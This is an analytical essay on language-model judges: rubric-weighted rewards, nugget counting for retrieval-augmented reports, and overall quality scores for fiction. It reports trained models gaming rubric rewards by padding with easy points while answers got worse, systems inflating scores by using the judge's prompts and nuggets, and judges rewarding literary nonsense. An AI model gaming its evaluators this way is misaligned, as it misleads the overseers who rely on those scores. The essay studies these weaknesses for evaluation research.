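One question concerned a company that had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the government had not yet published it in the Royal Gazette. Two of the former directors then bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The seller can still demand payment from the company. According to the model answer, the decisive provision is Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, which stops a company from using the directors' lack of authority as a defence against someone who dealt with it in good faith.

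Three of the essays reached the right conclusion without naming that section. One argued that outsiders could not be held to know about the change because it was still unpublished, which comes close to the reasoning behind the section. Examiner A gave this essay 1 out of 10, calling the missing section decisive. Examiner B gave it 7, describing the section as implicit but unnamed, and examiner C gave it 8. A gave the three essays 1, 1 and 2, while B and C gave them between 6 and 8.

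The regulation allows both readings. A correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 if the reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if it is "good", but the regulation does not specify how to treat a missing citation. On the 12 other essays, the examiners agreed about as well as the three leading models that the team studied most closely.

Most of the language models were closer to B and C. On the three disputed essays, 22 of the 26 averaged 5 or more, three were between A and the other two examiners, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A, with an average of 2.3. For the essay that the examiners gave 1, 7 and 8, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all pointed out that Section 1023/1 was missing, but still gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5.

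Claude's explanation for another of the three essays is more doubtful. Claude wrote that the candidate had based the answer on good faith under Section 1023/1, but Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro both noted that the essay did not name the section. If Claude meant that the candidate had cited it, this is the same kind of error as counting the orange juice as an explanation of vitamin C. Claude was also on the panel of Mahmoud and colleagues.

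Three essays on one question cannot show how lawyers or language models grade in general, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues deliberately did not have the examiners agree on a standard beforehand. But the case shows that whether a judge has given too much credit depends on what the criterion is meant to test. A score of 7 is too generous if the citation is essential, but if the argument is what counts, a score of 1 penalises a sound answer for leaving out the citation. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, recommends yes-or-no criteria that give credit for arguments and legal requirements, with an examiner writing or checking the rubric before grading begins. An examiner who follows that advice could make the good-faith argument and the citation of Section 1023/1 separate criteria and decide in advance how many points each is worth.

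## What a rubric's total score leaves out

A judge can mark every criterion correctly and still give the worse of two answers the higher score. The marks cover only what the rubric lists, and adding them up lets credit for one item make up for failure on another.

### From marks to a score

Mahmoud and colleagues combine the marks with this formula:

score = (weights of positive criteria met + weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ sum of all weights

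Negative criteria, which describe faults, have negative weights, but the formula ignores the minus signs.

Suppose an adult asks how to take paracetamol for a fever, and a judge marks two answers against this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the limit is 4 grams in 24 hours | 5 | met | met |
| Warns that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol | 4 | met | met |
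| Advises waiting at least four hours between doses | 3 | met | met |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 | not met | met |
| Recommends drinking plenty of fluids | 2 | not met | met |
| Gives a false dosage | −2 | avoided | not avoided |
| Points out of 19 | | 14 | 17 |

Answer A is short and correct. Answer B states all five required facts but adds, "For a high fever, take 1 gram every two hours." That comes to 12 grams a day, three times the limit given earlier in the answer, and it contradicts the advice to wait four hours. A judge that applies the criteria literally still marks all five as met. A scores 14/19, or 0.74, and B, the dangerous answer, scores 17/19, or 0.89.

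B loses two points for the false dosage but gains five for the doctor and the fluids. It loses nothing for the contradiction, because no criterion covers contradictions. Adding one with a weight of 3 would only produce a tie, at 17/22. For B to lose without that criterion, the false dosage would have to weigh more than 5, more than any other item in the rubric.

HealthBench uses a slightly different formula. It subtracts the points for faults and divides by the positive points alone, so A scores 12/17 (0.71) and B scores 15/17 (0.88). The two formulas rank the answers to any one prompt in the same order, so switching would not help. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which describes a method for writing rubrics, lists this problem among the predictable failures of rubric rewards, since partial credit can go to confidently wrong answers.

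Coherence affects the total only if the rubric has a criterion for it, as some do. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), one checklist for a request to write a sentence with the word "dense" gives a weight of 100 to whether the text contains the word and 75 to whether it is a coherent and grammatical sentence.

A rubric can just as easily leave out the relations between elements. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) gives an example from medical coding, in which each diagnosis gets a standard code. A response lists an external cause code, which records how an injury happened, as the patient's principal diagnosis. The coding rules forbid this, but the response meets all four criteria because the rubric requires only that the code appear.

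### How easy points offset a serious failure

A weighted sum treats all points as interchangeable, so strong performance on extras can offset failure on essentials, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes. The extras are also easier for a generator in training to earn. For example, it can add a reminder to drink fluids without the medical reasoning needed to recognise an emergency.

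*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how much such points are worth by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test made almost no difference because no criterion forbade it. These figures also include the judge's mistakes, so some of the 7.3 points may reflect the kind of over-crediting that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

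The same study then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a weighted sum of medical criteria. Its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. HealthBench has a separate set of criteria, agreed by physicians, on whether a response makes the right decision for the user. The study kept these out of training, and the model's score on them fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote a very long answer that failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of them requires that the referral to a doctor not be buried in the text.

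Both scores come from rubrics, so well-chosen criteria can detect this kind of damage. The study also tested whether adding up the points caused the loss. It kept the wording of the training criteria but grouped the criteria, and a response earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in that group. The score on the physicians' criteria then ended at 34.9 instead of 26.0. It ended at 36.7 when the judge read the whole list and gave a single overall score. Adding up the points therefore accounts for perhaps a third of the loss. The rest must have other causes, such as what the criteria cover or how the judge reads them.

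How marks are combined seems to matter less when no model is trained on the score. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) used rubrics only to evaluate responses and found that neither different weights nor a hierarchical grouping of criteria consistently improved accuracy. The design of the criteria mattered more. The scoring formula may have mattered less because ordinary responses have not adapted to it, whereas a generator in training has thousands of chances to learn which points are easy to earn.

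### What rubrics ask for

To find out what earns points, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts by what each requires the judge to check. They did the same for HealthBench. The table shows each category's share of the total weight.

| What the criterion checks | RubricHub | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| A topic is mentioned | 3.3% | 4.7% |
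| Certain items are listed | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| A specific fact is stated | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| A safety warning is included | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| The style or format is suitable | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All presence-based criteria** | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| The content is correct | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Something unwanted is absent | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| **All absence-based criteria** | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |

The small remainder fits neither group.

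About half the weight in RubricHub is for presence-based criteria that require specific facts, such as how blood volume changes in pregnancy, and criteria that a bare mention of a topic would satisfy have very little weight. But a response can state a fact correctly in one sentence and contradict it in the next, as answer B does. Mahmoud and colleagues' example of a criterion against internal contradictions also covers medical errors, and it belongs to the category with 3.6% of the weight.

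The training data had no negative weights. Faults appear instead as positive criteria, such as one requiring the response not to invent eligibility rules. The formula then gives the share of the total weight that the response earned.

Other collections have a similar imbalance. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), 415 of 3,934 criteria have negative weights. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. Criteria labelled as pitfalls make up 13.1% of the medical criteria and 14.5% of the science criteria. These figures are based on the number of criteria, not their weight, so they are only roughly comparable with the table.

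Some of those pitfalls in fact check whether an answer mentions something. One question in the medical set is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The rubric's only pitfall penalises an answer that recommends the full calculated dose without mentioning the risks of correcting the acidity too quickly. An answer could still recommend the full dose and avoid the penalty by adding a sentence about the risks.

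Desired content is easier to list than possible faults because it can be taken from a good answer. The models that wrote these medical and science rubrics worked from reference answers, which supply facts to require but contain few, if any, of the mistakes that other answers will make. Mahmoud and colleagues note that a response can be misleading, bloated, off the subject, overconfident or subtly false, each in countless ways. In the paracetamol example, the criterion about a false dosage would not catch an invented drug interaction or three paragraphs on the history of the thermometer.

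A broad criterion such as "contains no false statements" would catch the invented interaction, but the judge would have to check every claim in the response instead of looking for one fact. The criterion is also marked only as met or not met, so a response with ten false statements loses no more points than a response with one.

Gunjal and colleagues found that a model scored 37.2% on a HealthBench test whether or not its training rubrics included pitfalls. They suggest that the pitfalls were too vague or irrelevant, since writing a useful one means predicting how the generator will fail. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* similarly reports that negative criteria written by a language model covered only the errors that the model had anticipated.

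### Grading the same answers without the rubric

These omissions would matter less if answers that scored well on a rubric were usually better in other ways too. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this with the medical model they had trained using the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference panel compared the model's answers from before and after training, once with the rubrics and once without them.

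With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Excluding ties, 432 prompts had a majority verdict in both comparisons. On 304 of these, the panel preferred the trained model when judging with the rubric and the untrained model when judging without it. The opposite happened on only eight.

The table shows how training changed the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the medical test prompts and HealthBench.

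| Quality | Medical test prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Errors by the training judge cannot explain the 85.8%, because the panel applied the rubrics itself. But a better training judge reduces the drop in the overall rating. The rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and by 0.95 and 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B.

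However, the comparison without a rubric was slanted toward finding faults that the rubrics mostly left out, because its prompt told the panel to count false claims and to rate conciseness and relevance. Padding lowers the conciseness and relevance ratings, but a reader who wants thorough advice might mind it less. The loss of factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, although those ratings also come from language models rather than doctors.

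Two later studies found the same reversal in medicine. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same generator and medical prompts with a different training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. GPT-5.4, given the no-rubric prompt from Mahmoud and colleagues, preferred the trained model to the untrained one only 3.1% of the time. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a different generator and two other judges, neither given a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of medical comparisons, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 94%.

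Outside medicine, the results were mixed. In science, the same two judges disagreed almost completely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it in 90%. Both preferred the trained model in most dialogue comparisons and almost all writing comparisons. The study could not explain why training on rubrics worked so well for writing.

The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts with the rubric and the untrained model on 57% without it. The researchers note that this fits with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the generator had never trained on those rubrics, and its answers lengthened less on HealthBench, so the balance of the criteria may not be the reason.

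During training, the responses' share of the presence-based weight rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while their share of the absence-based weight fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Ryu and colleagues found almost the same pattern, with a gain of 15.0 points and a loss of 3.2. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between presence-based criteria and worse answers as correlational, and they recommend experiments that change the weights.

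The trained model's win rate rose from 3.1% to only 8.5% when Ryu and colleagues gave absence-based criteria more weight, and to 4.3% when they added two general criteria requiring everything in the response to be necessary and correct. The imbalance in weight is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. It could still be part of it, because giving a criterion more weight does not address faults that the criterion does not cover.

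Standard rubric training raised recall from 22.6% to 35.7% but cut precision, the share of a response's sentences that are both correct and necessary, from 46.6% to 25.5%. By the end of training, roughly three in four sentences were false or unnecessary, and the reward barely reflected this. The paper's explanation is that a rubric, like a nugget count, mainly measures recall.

### The case for rubrics

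Developers adopted rubrics because the alternatives have serious faults too. A reward model, for example, learns from people's preferences to give each response a single score, but it often learns to favour irrelevant features such as length. A rubric at least shows which criteria a response failed. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes rubric rewards as easier to interpret and less prone to over-optimisation than reward models that score a response as a whole.

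A judge can also score each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with direct scoring, their best rubric method achieved relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench is graded by rubric, so its result partly shows that training on rubrics improves rubric scores. The GPQA-Diamond improvement is smaller but more convincing because each question has a known answer.

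Some of the benefit comes from the reference answers behind the rubrics. In a smaller experiment, a model trained with direct scoring reached 23.9% on HealthBench, and giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Rubrics written without a reference answer did about as well, at 32.0%, and rubrics written with one reached 35.9%.

Rubrics also help judges tell good answers from damaged ones. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that practitioners had approved, made an altered version of each, and had judges of different sizes score both. With the rubric, every judge scored the approved answer above the altered one more often, and the smallest judges improved most.

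In the best training method in that study, the judge read the response with the whole rubric in view and gave one score from 1 to 10, instead of using the weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also got better results this way than by adding up separate marks. A list of criteria can evidently help a judge even when the sum of the marks is a poor reward.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* tests checklists on everyday requests instead of medical ones. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote a checklist for each request and scored responses on each item from 0 to 100, while small programs checked anything that code could verify exactly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then learned from pairs of better and worse responses. The version trained with checklists was the only one to improve on all five benchmarks, gaining about 4 points on FollowBench, 6 on InFoBench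 and 3 on Arena-Hard. The versions trained with two leading reward models, or with the same judge and no checklist, each got worse on at least one benchmark.

FollowBench and InFoBench resemble the training reward because they test whether a response meets a list of requirements. Arena-Hard does not resemble it, because its judge compares whole responses. The gain on Arena-Hard grew from 3.3 to 5.6 points after a correction for style, which suggests that the model had not simply learned to make its answers look impressive.

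This success may be partly due to a criterion the researchers added to every checklist after their first experiments, in which the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The criterion carried the maximum weight and required a direct answer without excessive or off-topic material. Unlike the models in the medical studies, this one also learned from a fixed set of responses, so it could not keep adjusting its answers to the judge's scores.

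In one of the study's examples, a judge detected incoherence only when it had a checklist. It scored two responses to a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, one correct and the other a jumble of Spanish, English and Chinese fragments. Without a checklist, the judge gave both responses 100. With a checklist that required an accurate and complete translation, it gave the correct response 95.2 and the jumble 0.

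The checklists did worse than Skywork, one of the two reward models, on some tests. On the safety questions in RewardBench, which measures how often a scoring method picks the better of two responses, the checklists were right 71.4% of the time and Skywork 93.0%. Training with Skywork also produced a much stronger generator on AlpacaEval than training with the checklists did.

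## Counting expected facts in generated reports

A list of nuggets works like a rubric with only presence-based criteria. Researchers use such lists mainly to test retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and writes an answer from what it finds, usually with citations. TREC assessors first counted nuggets by hand in 2003, for definition questions.

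### From documents to a score

Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe how AutoNuggetizer listed the expected facts, or nuggets, at TREC 2024. The 301 queries came from Bing's search logs, and an answer could have up to 400 words. For each query, GPT-4o worked through the documents that UMBRELA had labelled as at least related, updating a list of up to 30 nuggets of 1 to 12 words each, with the most important first. GPT-4o then used a second prompt to label each nugget "vital" or "okay", and the tool kept the 20 most important.

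GPT-4o then labelled how far each answer supported the nuggets, up to ten at a time, without giving reasons. An answer can support a nugget without sharing any of its words. The main score ignores the okay nuggets and gives no credit for partial support:

strict vital recall = vital nuggets fully supported ÷ all vital nuggets

One query asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, which carried enslaved Africans to the Americas. The table shows five of the nuggets for this query, with GPT-4o's labels for one answer.

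| Nugget | Importance | Label |
|---|---|---|
| African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | vital | supported |
| African rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | vital | not supported |
| African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | vital | partially supported |
| African rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | vital | supported |
| African rulers' trade led to increased internal slavery | okay | partially supported |

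If these five were the whole list, strict vital recall would be 2/4, or 0.50. Including the okay nugget gives 2/5, or 0.40. *RAVine* (Xu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses a more generous formula, with half credit for partial support and half weight for okay nuggets, which gives 2.75/4.5, or 0.61, for the same answer and labels.

In some evaluations, each nugget is a question with a list of acceptable answers, which can prevent double counting. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two documents, one putting the Statue of Liberty's height at 305 feet and the other at 93 metres. A list of statements might include both as separate nuggets, but a single question about the height can accept either answer.

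### What the count misses

Suppose an answer to the query about African rulers states all four vital facts and scores 1. Shuffling its sentences leaves the score at 1, even if the result is hard to follow. The score also stays at 1 if the answer spends most of its 400 words on how the ships were rigged and only half a sentence on the firearms. An answer can even arrange true facts into a false account and still score 1.

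Contradictions are only slightly more likely to affect the score. If the answer adds that African rulers refused to trade with Europeans, a careful judge might withhold credit for the first nugget. But the judge is prompted only to decide whether the answer captures each nugget, and one sentence still captures that one. Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, point out that contradictions and misinformation have the same effect on nugget counts as any other content that matches no nugget.

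Padding is easier to control. TREC's 400-word limit discourages adding sentences just because some might match. Another measure, nugget density, divides the number of nuggets covered by the number of sentences. Every sentence without a nugget therefore lowers the score, whether it is useless or explains how two facts are connected.

Pradeep and colleagues limit their claims to recall. Mayfield and colleagues list four questions to ask about any report, including whether its information fits together in a useful form. They call this question crucial but leave it for others to work on. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test of systems that write research summaries, measures organisation separately by having a judge compare each generated report with a reference report. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in most comparisons.

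### What a system gains from knowing the evaluation

Nugget counting depends on the system having no information about which facts the judge will look for. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the system has that information. They used 19 report requests from a TREC 2024 task and ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. Assessors had written 10 to 20 nuggets for each request without help from a language model. The judge was Auto-ARGUE, which used Llama 3.3 70B to look for the nuggets in each sentence and check the citations.

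The system under test, Crucible, used the same Llama model. It drafts its own nuggets from the documents it retrieves, extracts sentences that answer them and assembles these into a report with citations. Dietz and colleagues gave it the judge's prompts and the assessors' nuggets, first separately and then together. The percentages below are relative to the unmodified system's scores.

To test the effect of the prompts, the team had Crucible run the judge's own checks on its candidate sentences and discard the ones that failed, while still working from its own nuggets. Filtering out sentences with poor citations raised citation support, the share of citations that back up their sentence, by 18% to 20%. Filtering out sentences that covered none of Crucible's nuggets raised nugget density by 11% to 140%. Recall of the assessors' nuggets mostly fell because the filters only remove sentences,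 although they sometimes helped in short reports.

To test the effect of the nuggets, the team replaced Crucible's drafts with the assessors' list. Recall rose by 44% to 59%. With both the nuggets and the prompts, recall, density, citation support and the share of relevant sentences all reached 0.97 to 0.99.

The large gain in recall therefore came from knowing the nuggets, while the prompts alone mainly improved the citation and density scores. Neither test shows that the reports became worse. A report written from the assessors' list contains more of what the assessors wanted, and the team read the sentences to confirm that they covered the nuggets. But the score no longer measures whether the system could have identified those facts by itself, and Dietz and colleagues do not regard the near-perfect scores as real achievements.

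The team informally compared two reports on one request, one from the unmodified system and one written with both kinds of knowledge, but did not have assessors regrade the reports. The team could not agree which of the two had more relevant facts, though one member trusted the second report's citations more.

Results from TREC 2025 also give reason to doubt the citation scores. On one task, a team raised its citation support from 0.83 to 0.99 by filtering with the judge's prompt, and the judge scored all the team's filtered versions between 0.97 and 0.99. On another task, where people checked the citations, the team's versions scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks differed in other ways, so the judge's prompt may not account for the whole gap.

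Giving Crucible the complete list of nuggets is an extreme case, but it also produced some of the same nuggets without the list. One was about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson, who had sued over the weedkiller Roundup. A system that drafts nuggets as part of its normal work can therefore gain some of this advantage without a leak.

### Human nuggets, secrecy and citation checks

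Nuggets are harder to guess when people write them, but writing them is slow. TREC assessors needed about two and a half hours per query to write a list from scratch, and about one hour to edit a list that GPT-4o had drafted. Pradeep and colleagues take the hour as a sign that the assessors were thinking carefully, not just approving the draft. But even careful editors may keep the draft's selection of important facts.

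Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes that an expert first read some anonymous answers and highlight important passages or make notes. A language model then turns each note into a clearly worded nugget. The expert can see which answers the nugget would match and change the wording before accepting it.

Experts label each nugget "must have", "should have" or "avoid". An "avoid" nugget penalises wrong or off-topic content, which an ordinary count leaves out. Like a negative criterion in a rubric, it only catches faults that someone has thought of in advance. The tool is a prototype, and Dietz does not test whether its nuggets rank systems better than edited drafts do.

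A second safeguard is to keep the evaluation data secret. Mayfield and colleagues require assessors to create the nuggets and hide them from the systems, and *Insider Knowledge* recommends testing systems on platforms that conceal the data. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz and colleagues warn that hiding the nuggets achieves little if a language model can predict them. They suggest having a model guess the nuggets, then checking how much the ranking of systems changes when the guesses replace the real ones.

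Checking citations separately can catch some false statements that a nugget count misses. At TREC 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues had assessors compare each sentence with the first document it cited, giving 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first has a citation that partly supports it, the second has one that fully supports it, and the third has no citation. Dividing the 1.5 points by the two citations gives a precision of 0.75, and dividing them by the three sentences gives a recall of 0.5.

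This check exposes invented claims, but it does not test whether a sentence is useful. One request at TREC 2025 was about the impact of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business. One answer included a sentence that said the impact of sport has many sides and then repeated those four topics. The sentence was rated fully supported because the cited document covered them. Two contradictory sentences can also both pass if they cite documents that disagree.

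### When nugget scores agree with human assessors

The main argument for automatic nugget counts is that they rank systems much as human assessors do. Kendall's tau measures this agreement, and is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Pradeep and colleagues compared rankings of 45 sets of answers submitted to TREC 2024. The fully automatic ranking had a tau of 0.887 with one in which assessors edited automatically drafted nuggets and marked the answers by hand. When the assessors also wrote the nuggets from scratch, tau was 0.727.

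Part of that difference arises because the first comparison used 36 queries and the second used 20. With 20 queries, the first figure falls to 0.826. The rest of the difference may be because the drafts influenced the assessors who edited them.

Agreement was lower in the newer *DoGMaTiQ* experiments. Li and colleagues compared fully automatic with fully manual rankings on two TREC tasks and found tau values of 0.586 and 0.505. Using human nuggets with the automatic judge raised these values only to 0.630 and 0.578. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from deciding whether a report contains a nugget, not from choosing the nuggets.

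In all these comparisons, the human ranking is also based on nugget counts, so it doesn't reward good order or penalize padding. A high tau shows that a language model can do the assessors' counting for them, but it is not evidence that the report with the highest count is the most coherent.

Scores can also differ widely even when the rankings are similar. At TREC 2025, assessors and GPT-4.1 both marked 20 sets of answers against the same human-edited nuggets, and GPT-4.1 gave all 20 a higher score. The set that the assessors ranked first scored 0.39 with them and 0.48 with GPT-4.1, which ranked it second. Their lowest-scoring set got 0.06 from them and 0.12 from GPT-4.1. In 2024, GPT-4o had been stricter than the assessors, marking 27% of the edited nuggets as fully supported compared with their 36%. A score from one judge therefore cannot be compared directly with a score from another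 judge or a person.

Agreement is much weaker for individual queries than for averages over many queries. When Pradeep and colleagues calculated tau for each query separately, it averaged only 0.36 to 0.54 for the fully automatic scores, depending on the formula and the type of human nuggets. They consider the method inadequate for finding what went wrong in a particular answer.

The best systems are also hard to rank, and a few very poor ones can raise tau without making the comparison at the top more reliable. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on relevance labels in which tau fell from 0.89 for 75 systems to 0.51 for the top 20. With their own nuggets, tau was still 0.748 on a smaller set of 12 systems. However, these were the systems each team had given the highest priority, not necessarily the best 12, and an automatic judge did the marking for both rankings.

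Agreement is also likely to fail when systems use the judge, or something like it, to produce their answers. In a test with relevance labels, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* reordered the search results of 60 systems by UMBRELA's labels. The results improved according to human assessors, but tau between UMBRELA's ranking of the systems and the assessors' ranking fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the assessors.

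Li and colleagues found a similar problem with nuggets on a TREC 2025 task. Ten of the 59 submissions used Crucible with a Llama model, and their scores were greatly inflated when Llama also wrote the nuggets for the evaluation. The resulting ranking had a tau of 0.319 with a ranking based on human nuggets, compared with 0.734 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the nuggets. Llama's nuggets were also less tailored to the requests, so the inflated scores may not explain the whole difference in tau.

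## Overall scores without a checklist: literary markers and polish

A judge that gives one overall score has no list of expected facts, so it has to use its own criteria for what makes a text good. The choice of criteria is especially open for fiction, because a story contains few facts to check.

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, has tested what OpenAI's models reward in fiction. He started with three very plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then rewrote them many times with words from set categories, such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and had the models rate the literary quality of each version out of 10. A March 2026 AFP report in The Star, *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, describes the results.

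One of the most extreme versions begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum" and goes on to describe photons whispering prayers. Götterdämmerung is the twilight of the gods, and an eschaton is the end of the world. A cryptographic hash is a code computed from a piece of data, so nothing can bleed through it. The text also no longer mentions the man, the street or the rain. GPT rated this version highly. Heilig tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and they consistently preferred the nonsense, even with reasoning switched on.

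The original text is three flat sentences, so a low score is fair. Many readers would prefer a version with a little film-noir atmosphere, so a higher score for moderate rewriting is reasonable. The scoring goes wrong at the far end of the series, where the literary words remain but no longer describe a scene. AFP gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the vocabulary itself caused the high ratings, because the rewriting changed the imagery, sentence structure and meaning as well. The result looks a little like experimental poetry, and a judge asked about literary quality may read it that way. Testing an equally disjointed version that used only plain words would help to separate these explanations.

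The wording of the prompt probably matters too, since judges without a rubric marked padded answers down when Mahmoud and colleagues told them to rate conciseness.

Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could make GPT's evaluation of it more or less favourable. Taste cannot explain this result, because a decorative phrase has no bearing on whether an argument is sound. But since the effect went in both directions, literary words do not always make the evaluation more favourable.

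Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed GPT output that labelled some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that someone at OpenAI modified the model to recognise them. The phrases may instead have been in the later models' training data. Either way, they are no longer a fair test, and a judge that recognises them may still reward new nonsense.

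### Whether people would do better

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, told AFP that nonsense can "short circuit" a model's judgment. But he added that it was "not clear to me that it's so very different for human beings", because almost every form of intelligence has blind spots and biases.

People judge literary style on more than the words. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) examines attribution bias, in which the supposed author of a text affects how both people and language models rate it. But this differs from a weakness for grand vocabulary, and AFP mentions no human ratings of Heilig's phrases, so Shevlin's comparison, though plausible, is untested.

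Even if people have the same weakness, it may do more harm in a model. Editors' tastes differ, so a trick that works on one may fail on the next, but a single model can grade every submission, and anyone who discovers its weakness can exploit it each time. Shevlin warned that processes with little human oversight could be "ripe for exploitation", and gave the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, note that AAAI, a large AI conference, has already added a language model to its reviewers for 2026.

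### Whether model judges shaped GPT-5's own prose

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) listed writing among the areas where the model performed best, and Fortune (2025) quoted the company's promise of "literary depth and rhythm". Heilig, however, found some of the model's literary prose close to nonsense. In August 2025 he conjectured that OpenAI had, in effect, optimised GPT-5 to write text that other language models rate highly rather than text that people find coherent.

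The conjecture fits his ratings. If a judge gives high scores to strings of literary words, a generator that learns from those scores will probably produce more such strings. AFP also reports that in Heilig's tests such effects could pass from one model version to the next when models judged each other's work.

But this evidence is circumstantial, because it shows what GPT models reward as judges, not how OpenAI trained GPT-5. A model would probably have similar preferences as a writer and as a judge even if it had been trained without a judge, since the same network does both. Human raters may also have contributed by choosing striking phrases when they compared short samples. Some human readers did like the results, including the Substack writer thezvi, who in *GPT-5s Are Alive* called better writing one of the model's two big gains.

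Researchers can test whether this mechanism is possible by training a model against a judge known to favor certain words. Confirming that it happened to GPT-5 would require OpenAI's training records.

### When plain words replace literary ones

If literary words alone earned high scores, replacing them with plain ones should lower a good text's score. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) tried this on passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. Each passage had six altered versions, five with a different kind of damage each and a sixth with all five kinds. Two models that reason before answering, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen's QwQ, scored the originals and the altered versions out of 10.

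Morrison opens *Beloved* by calling a house "spiteful" and "full of a baby's venom". The vocabulary edit replaced "spiteful" with "mean" and "venom" with "anger". The table shows how many points each kind of edit took off the score on average.

| Edit | DeepSeek R1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary: common synonyms for sophisticated words | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery: no metaphors or sensory details | 0.56 | 0.60 |
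| Rhythm: uniform short sentences | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Voice: neutral, generic prose | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Structure: simpler, more fragmented sentences | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All five edits | 5.64 | 3.80 |

Simplifying the vocabulary lowered scores the least with both models. Grander wording did not prevent a drop. The voice edit of *Beloved* gives the house "a malevolent presence", which is grander than "spiteful", but DeepSeek R1 still scored it 1.7 points lower than the original.

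In another of Moëll's tests, difficult language was not enough to earn a high score. DeepSeek R1 rated 30 texts, ranging from famous novels to anonymous forum posts. The news articles were the hardest to read by a standard readability formula, at a US twelfth-grade level, but scored only about 6 out of 10, while most of the literary passages scored 9 or 10 despite averaging a seventh-grade level. However, the prompt also required the model to sort each text into a category such as literature or news, so the scores may partly reflect the prestige of the category.

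Moëll's and Heilig's experiments tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. In Moëll's study, "structure" means sentence complexity, not whether the text makes sense. Every edited passage that Moëll prints is still understandable. A judge that rewarded elaborate sentences regardless of their meaning could produce the same table.

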